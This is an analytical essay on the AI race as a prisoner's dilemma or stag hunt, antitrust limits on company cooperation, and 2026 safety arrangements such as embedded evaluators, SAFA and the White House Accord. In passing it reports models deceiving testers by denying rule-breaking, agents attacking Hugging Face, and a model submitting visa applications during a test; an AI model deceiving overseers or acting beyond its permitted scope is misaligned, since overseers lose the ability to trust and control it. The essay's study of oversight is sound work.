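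*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay on a personal website, argues that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lasting prisoner's dilemma. Overfishing eventually leaves too few fish for cheating to be worthwhile, but a lead in AI may grow with use. Countries can also punish one another over decades of climate negotiations, while the first company to build AGI might win for good, and its rivals may not see the breakthrough coming. Under these assumptions, a company does best by racing while its rivals hold back, although mutual restraint is best for humanity.

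The argument also requires the winner to survive and control what it has built. The essay accepts that if racers are likely to lose control, the race starts to look like a stag hunt. Katja Grace, who writes about AI's long-term risks, is among those who argue that the race isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh's formal models, which let companies adjust their speed, also produce a stag hunt at some levels of danger.

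A simple calculation shows where the two sides part. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a company, losing costs it 10 and a disaster costs both companies 90. If both pause, each gets 0. A company that builds alone wins unless there is a disaster, and if both build, each is equally likely to win. The probability of disaster is the same whether one or both build:

| Probability of disaster | R | T | P | S | Critical belief |
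|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | None |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −9 | −18 | 100% |
| 15% | 0 | −5 | −13.5 | −22 | 63% |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 | 44% |
| 30% | 0 | −20 | −27 | −34 | 26% |

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when a company's estimate rises above 10%. A company that raises its estimate from 5% to 15% will pause if it is at least 63% confident that its rival will. Both companies have to raise their estimates, because one that still believes 5% will build whether or not its rival pauses.

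The severity of a disaster matters as much as its probability. If a disaster were only as bad for a company as losing the race, the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma until the probability of disaster reached 50%. Shareholders might see the two outcomes as equally bad, since they can lose no more than their investment in either case. The threshold would be much lower for an executive who also counts the deaths of family and friends.

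The more a company fears losing, the more trust it needs. If the harm from losing were 30 instead of 10, the critical belief at a 15% risk of disaster would rise from 63% to 77%. But this fear doesn't affect the threshold, because it doesn't change what the company gets by building alone. Warnings about the terrible consequences of letting a rival win are therefore a reason to demand better assurance, but they don't by themselves make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

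The calculation assumes that a company building alone is no safer than two companies racing, which is doubtful. A lone builder could take its time, and if this halved the probability of disaster, the game would no longer be a stag hunt. When two builders face a 15% risk, a lone builder would face 7.5% and get 2.5 on average, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. When two builders face 25%, a company does better to pause whether or not its rival does, because joining the race would double the risk. Calling the race a stag hunt therefore requires an estimate of how dangerous one careful company would be, as well as how dangerous the race is.

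The companies' statements don't settle the dispute. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called for government support for a global slowdown. The acknowledgment suggests that P is above S, and the call for support suggests that R is above P. Both inequalities hold in either game, and the statement doesn't show what a company would do if it were certain that everyone else had slowed down.

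A well-documented loss of control may raise every company's estimate of the risk, so an incident report can help rivals cooperate on the pace of development as well as prevent the same accident. Evidence that competitors would soon steal or copy a winning model could also encourage cooperation by making it less valuable to win. But a company that expects to win safely will not change course because of a risk it thinks applies only to others.

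### Antitrust law as a cost of cooperating

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, such as price fixing, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A company that publishes its work without consulting anyone has made no agreement, so the legal risk falls mainly on joint arrangements. That risk lowers R and leaves S largely unchanged.

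Suppose the two firms in the main example have a 10% chance of losing an antitrust suit if both share, with actual damages of 6 for each firm. US courts normally triple antitrust damages, so each firm's expected cost is 10% of 18, or 1.8. This lowers R to 8.2 and raises the critical belief from 71% to 96%. Without tripling, the critical belief would be 78%. An expected cost above 2 would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

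The antitrust risk depends on what the companies share. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares reports of incidents, model vulnerabilities and malicious uses to the cyber-threat information that US agencies approved for sharing in 2014. Discussions of release dates, training budgets, capabilities or the pace of development are riskier, because companies compete on them. Technical standards can also create risk if they affect what each company may sell.

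An agreement to pause carries the most legal risk. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily treat it as an agreement to restrict output. He makes a similar point about OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to success and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting a rival would probably require an agreement.

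Existing laws offer partial protection from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual loss. Joint experiments and exchanges of research results could qualify, but the law excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act's antitrust exemption already covers AI safety research, but would prefer Congress to say so explicitly.

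European Union guidance also favours joint research, particularly when each partner contributes something the other lacks. Two companies with different testing methods would fit that description better than two with similar ones. The guidance that Felstead quotes concerns research and development, so it gives little reassurance to companies that want to agree on a slower pace.

On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's call for slower development, four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the United States. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down on its own and object only to an agreement. That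 distinction matters in a stag hunt because a company that would slow down only if its rivals did needs some assurance about them, and an agreement, the most direct assurance, is legally risky.

The allegations are untested, and public praise for an idea falls short of a binding plan. But even a weak case can make lawyers cautious.

### Exemption, guidance or neither

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, but OpenAI disagreed that one was necessary. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, and compared this to cooperation between airlines. The two positions may be closer than they sound, since the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation, not a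 broader agreement to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Airlines would similarly find it harder to agree to fly less than to exchange warnings about dangerous approaches to an airport.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an antitrust exemption limited to information about loss of control over AI, cyber or biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take companies' data. It would protect several of the exchanges in the earlier table, but not an agreement about pace. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. MeriTalk reports that a Senate vote to begin debate on that bill failed in July. Congress was still negotiating the bill's contents at the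 start of December. Democrats won both houses in November's elections, so any proposal that fails this year will face a different Congress in January.

Felstead goes further and suggests amending the joint research law to allow restrictions on output when a specific danger appears, such as a new hazardous capability. The process would be public, limited in time and open to review. This would help with the kind of pause that existing exemptions don't cover. It would be hard to decide who judges whether the danger is real, because companies under commercial strain might also welcome a pause.

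Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said on 17 September that the government was considering a milder solution, updating its cybersecurity guidelines to cover AI threats. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* quotes him as saying that any leading laboratory could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

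Companies have had little official guidance to rely on. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for ideas for a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. The Justice Department published a memo on AI on 3 December, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as a reminder of companies' existing obligations rather than new rules.

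Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. Some recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department says how it views a specific plan before companies carry it out. One expert doubted that agencies could legally accept safety as a justification for reduced competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected professional engineers' claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

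Guidance is quicker than legislation and easier to correct, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs. Courts may find it persuasive, according to Mondaq, but the September lawsuit could have gone ahead even if the Justice Department had approved of everything the companies did. In the two-firm example, guidance that cut the chance of losing a suit from 10% to 5% would lower the critical belief from 96% to 82%. A business review letter would probably help most with exchanges that are already likely to be legal, such as joint tests.

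A legal duty to report incidents would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. It would also solve the prisoner's dilemma in the table, as long as the penalty for not reporting exceeded the gain from it. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

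### Joint rules and the leading companies' advantage

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said in September that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption seemed to be "moat digging", or protecting themselves from new competitors. Infocom reports a similar concern from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI company Cohere, who thinks calls for stricter safety could let the leading laboratories set the rules for everyone else and so preserve their lead.

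The leaders could do this without lowering safety standards. If they agree that every new model must pass an expensive test, they can spread the cost over many customers, but a new company may be unable to afford the test. Whoever sets the passing mark can also influence whether a rival's product reaches the market. Several experts the Chamber consulted were wary of special protection, and one pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

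Companies' enthusiasm for an agreement is poor evidence that the public will benefit from it. Suppose a joint rule keeps competitors out and adds 2 to each firm's profit when both follow it. R rises from 10 to 12, and the critical belief falls from 71% to 56%. The firms find it easier to cooperate, but the extra profit comes at their customers' expense.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, dispute some economists' view that high training costs and the advantage of having many users will leave AI with only a few companies. If they are right, joint rules deserve more scrutiny because they could suppress more competition. A barrier to a third company would matter less in an industry that could support only two.

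Ownership ties add to the concern. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI. In the two-firm example, each firm would need about that large a stake in the other to make sharing risk-dominant. But OpenAI has no comparable stake in Microsoft, so the tie could reduce competition without producing much trust.

Companies can make a safety arrangement less of a barrier to competition by publishing the tests, letting new companies join on the same terms, and letting each member decide when to release its own models. An independent body could set the passing mark. If the leading companies supported a rule only while they controlled who could pass it, Ferguson's suspicion would look well founded.

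## Judging the safety agreements between AI companies

Between September and early December 2026, the leading AI companies announced, signed or negotiated at least six safety arrangements, in addition to two older ones. Most do little to change what a company earns by acting alone. The more useful ones give rivals evidence about what a company is doing, and a few only state an intention.

### What to ask of an agreement

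To judge an agreement, an analyst needs to know what each company must do and what it loses if the others don't do the same. The analyst also needs to know how and how soon anyone would notice a breach, what consequences would follow, and whether the agreement takes effect only when enough companies join.

The answers show how the agreement changes S, T and P, and how long a firm that breaks it can keep collecting T. But if the duty is too vague for anyone to break, the other answers don't matter.

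| Arrangement | What a company must do | What it risks if others don't | How a breach would show | Cost of a breach | Waits for enough companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement | Pass on warnings of flaws and threats | Helping rivals for nothing | Members may notice one that never contributes | None known | Covers members only |
| Mutual tests of 2025 | Test the other's released models | Bad publicity | Quickly, as each expects the other's results | Probably no second exercise | Needed both |
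| Cross-testing contract (in negotiation) | Allow tests and keep no data | Little, as both must sign | Hardly at all if a company secretly keeps data | Damages, if a court finds a breach | Needs both |
| Embedded evaluators | Open internal systems to outsiders | Bad publicity and leaks | The evaluators can publish | Public criticism | No |
| Standards body (planned) | Not settled | Paying for tests that rivals skip | Tests, audits and incident reports | Not settled | Not settled |
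| White House Accord | Set up controls, an internal team and an outside audit | The expense | Missed deadlines, then audits | No formal penalty | No |

### Warnings and mutual tests

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced models. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. A member that discovers an attack therefore already knows whom to tell and on what terms, which makes sharing a little easier. But a member that receives information without sharing any faces no known penalty.

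If the earlier guesses about security warnings are right, sending warnings only to members that contribute would cut the critical belief from 50% to 25%. The Forum could show that the agreement works by publishing how many warnings each member sends and how many lead another member to fix something. If one or two members send nearly all the warnings, the others are free riding.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025. According to Mint, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm. Each company could learn from the other because their models had different weaknesses. But these comparisons don't show whether either company's models were safe.

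The exercise mainly changed beliefs, since each company saw the other go through with it. How strong this evidence is depends on how many unreliable companies would have done the same. Suppose Anthropic was 60% confident beforehand that OpenAI would cooperate on something bigger. If every reliable company would go through with a low-risk test, and 80% of unreliable ones would too, Anthropic's confidence should rise only to 65%. Letting a rival test a model that is already on sale carries little risk, so the exercise is weak evidence that either company would let the other test an unreleased one.

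In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. According to Mint, each would use an API, the interface customers' software uses to reach a model, and would agree not to keep the other's data. Rai (2026) noted on 22 September, in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, that nobody had presented the agreement as complete and that its details might change. It should count as a proposal until one of the companies says they have signed it.

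If the companies sign, the contract will change their payoffs. Customers can already buy access to these models, so the contract's most useful part may be the rule against keeping data, which makes copying harder. Under the earlier guess for tests of released models, a rule that halved a company's loss from being the only one to allow tests would cut the critical belief from 50% to 25%. Neither company would need even that much confidence to sign, because the contract binds neither until both have signed.

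A court can award damages only if someone proves a breach, and a company that secretly kept its rival's data would leave few traces. A company could also honour the contract while testing lazily. The best evidence of success would be a dated list of flaws that one company found and the other fixed. If the companies publish nothing, or only praise, outsiders should assume that the tests change little.

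The companies justify the contract by saying that a competitor will find problems their own testers miss. Mint expects regulators to take an interest in how the contract affects competition and the influence of the two leading developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and that many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it evaluates AI models and is preparing to place its own staff inside AI companies. The July attack still supports the argument, since no test through a customer's interface would have caught it.

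### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on why the AI industry should slow down. His plan has three parts: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for anyone else.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports other reactions from the same day. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

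These replies only state an intention about the pace of development. They set no speed, so no company can break its word. The replies are also weak evidence of what the companies will do. Aumann's objection to promises applies here, since a company that planned to keep racing would also have praised the essay. A delay that costs a company sales would be better evidence, as long as the company had no other reason for it.

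Amodei argues that developers need time to understand the dangers of their systems before building stronger ones. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that President Trump has dismissed warnings of existential threats as fabrications. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, rejects coordination across the industry and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products' safety. His position gives the other companies a reason to doubt that everyone will slow down. A company willing to slow down only if all its rivals did would have to change his mind or accept a slowdown that excludes Meta.

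### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic acted on its own commitment within about five weeks. In *An update on independent evaluators*, dated 15 October 2026, it announced that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received office space, company computers and access to internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

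METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require cuts only in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and some details of how its models are built. If METR thinks Anthropic has cut too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what is missing, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains. This lets outsiders learn of a dispute they could not otherwise see.

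UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle see less but, like METR, can publish without permission. Those at the bottom, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish the results. Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that it "works with independent evaluators" unless it specifies what those evaluators can see and publish.

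Anthropic says it wants to answer to the public but can't publish everything, because some information would help attackers or competitors. It compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs uses the same comparison to criticize the company in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He says large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He still prefers the arrangement to nothing, and proposes that Anthropic add evaluators as its models grow more capable.

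A bank also can't refuse its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose its own evaluators, houses them and can presumably ask them to leave. Researchers had already worried that AI companies could influence reviews by controlling access and publication. Letting evaluators publish freely addresses part of that worry, but evaluators who want to keep their access may still soften their criticism.

Evaluators change firms' beliefs about each other more than their payoffs, partly by speeding up detection. Suppose two firms in the tempting variant deal with each other monthly and value next month's payoffs at 90% of this month's. If each needs a year to find out that the other has stopped sharing, it must be about 90% confident in the other before it will share. If each finds out after three months, 34% confidence is enough. Quarterly reports from evaluators could therefore build far more trust than an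 annual audit. But a rival deciding whether to slow down also wants to know how fast Anthropic is advancing, which METR's reports may not cover because its remit is risks and safety practices.

Anthropic's move also resembles sharing first in the two-firm example, where firm A needs to be only 56% confident that B will follow. Anthropic may have needed even less confidence. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, points out that a model going rogue is a business risk for the company that built it. If preventing accidents saves Anthropic more than the evaluators cost, it gains from having them whatever its rivals do. The public would still benefit, but OpenAI could not infer from the move that Anthropic would accept a loss to cooperate.

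As of mid-October, OpenAI had promised a similar arrangement but had not yet set it up. A named team working inside OpenAI, with similar rights to publish, would show that the company had responded to Anthropic's first move. At Anthropic, the best sign would be that METR published an embarrassing report and the team kept its access. Complaints about excessive cuts, long silences, or a team that stays at six people while the company grows would suggest that the arrangement is failing.

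### A standards body without a regulator

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Reports differ on whether SAFA already exists, but OpenAI's statement and The Information both described a plan, and it appears not to have launched by early December.

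The companies first wanted the government involved. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, citing The Information, that the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

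SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and define what the companies' existing voluntary promises require in practice. It would also decide who is qualified to audit an AI company. The working group has not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members think the Commerce Department's testing centre lacks the resources to examine increasingly complex models. But a second tester could duplicate the centre's work.

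*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have modelled SAFA on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Hassabis had drawn the same comparison in July, when he proposed a standards body with US government backing. FINRA is supervised by a federal agency and can fine or expel brokers, who must belong to it to deal with the public. Without government backing for SAFA, a member it expelled could go on selling its models.

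SAFA's effect on payoffs will therefore depend on how much its approval is worth to firms. If losing approval lowered a firm's payoff by 3 in the tempting variant, the penalty would work like the nuclear utilities' shared accident bill and make mutual sharing an equilibrium. Approval might be worth that much if government buyers or insurers required it. If nobody requires it, SAFA may end up like the chemical industry's programme before independent certification, when members could benefit from its reputation without doing the work.

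The first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. In the five-firm example where at least four must share, if only three firms share, each of those three loses 5. The real loss may be smaller, because three careful companies can still prevent their own accidents. SAFA could reduce it further by applying its most expensive rules only after a set number of companies with comparable models have accepted them.

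The founders believe common standards would make promises comparable and give testers agreed methods, neither of which Congress or the White House has provided. Critics fear that the founders will decide which models need assessment and so make it harder for others to compete, especially developers of open models. One person who had been involved with the Frontier Model Forum was more generally skeptical, saying that companies and politicians sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new body.

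SAFA would earn some trust if it failed a founder's model and the founder delayed the release. Its critics would have a strong case if it repeatedly found fault with outsiders' models but never with a founder's. A launch in spring rather than winter would mean little, since standards take time to draft. But if SAFA had appointed its officers and still had no standards a year later, it would look like a way of answering criticism.

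### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats. It also promises to have an internal team check these controls, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee review compliance.

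The Accord states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. This is close to Zuckerberg's own position, which makes Meta's signature less surprising. The Accord also doesn't ask companies to coordinate with one another, which is partly why it could attract six of them, while SAFA has three.

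Supporters of the voluntary pact say that it combines safety with progress. Trump has called the commitments morally binding. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, puts that phrase in quotation marks and describes the whole approach as self-regulation. Trump also planned a ten-member board to oversee AI safety, and he backed the rapid expansion of data centres on the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Companies that want the government's help with data centres risk losing it if they break a promise to the president.

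The administration has since become more demanding. In October, the White House's AI task force told companies to report any rogue behaviour and fix it immediately, after a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

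CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines that the task force and the companies set on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum standards for those controls. The companies made a weaker promise about the board, saying only that they "will aim to" have a committee meet by that date.

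Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement, although it remains nonbinding. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company still faces no penalty for missing a date. Both are right, because the dates improve companies' beliefs about their rivals by showing which ones have kept a simple promise, but change payoffs only through embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

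Those consequences, like any other penalty for withholding, would have to lower a firm's payoff by more than 3 to make sharing risk-dominant in the tempting variant, and by more still if outsiders missed some breaches. Far more people will notice a company that has no auditor in January than one whose auditor sees only what the company chooses to show.

A company also loses little by complying with the Accord when others don't. It pays for an auditor and some controls, which may prevent its own accidents, and it doesn't give away research or time. So all six companies could comply without showing that they would cooperate if they had more to lose. SAFA plans to decide who is qualified to audit an AI company, but it may not do so before the first auditors are appointed, so each company will probably have to choose one without that guidance.

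Naming six auditors by 1 January would show only that the companies can meet a deadline. It would mean more if the auditors could publish their findings and a company changed or delayed a model because of them. The Accord will be failing if dates pass without comment from the task force, or if companies say they comply but no outsider can check.

### Declarations of principle

Two international texts require less or are harder to enforce. King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, with executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attending. Under one principle, developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.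 They are a statement of intent, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that a company had broken them.

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, have agreed under the Paris call for AI safety and security to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut down systems when things go wrong. Six governments have also backed the call, but the US and Chinese governments have not, and neither Google nor Meta has signed it.

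Keeping the promise to shut systems down could be expensive. A company that turned off a popular model while Google's kept running would lose customers, perhaps for good, so P−S is large, and the largest competitors have made no such promise. It isn't clear how anyone would enforce the commitment. The first time a signatory's profitable system goes wrong, its response will show whether the promise changes what companies do. Rivals can watch how quickly it acts and whether it acts before a government tells it to.
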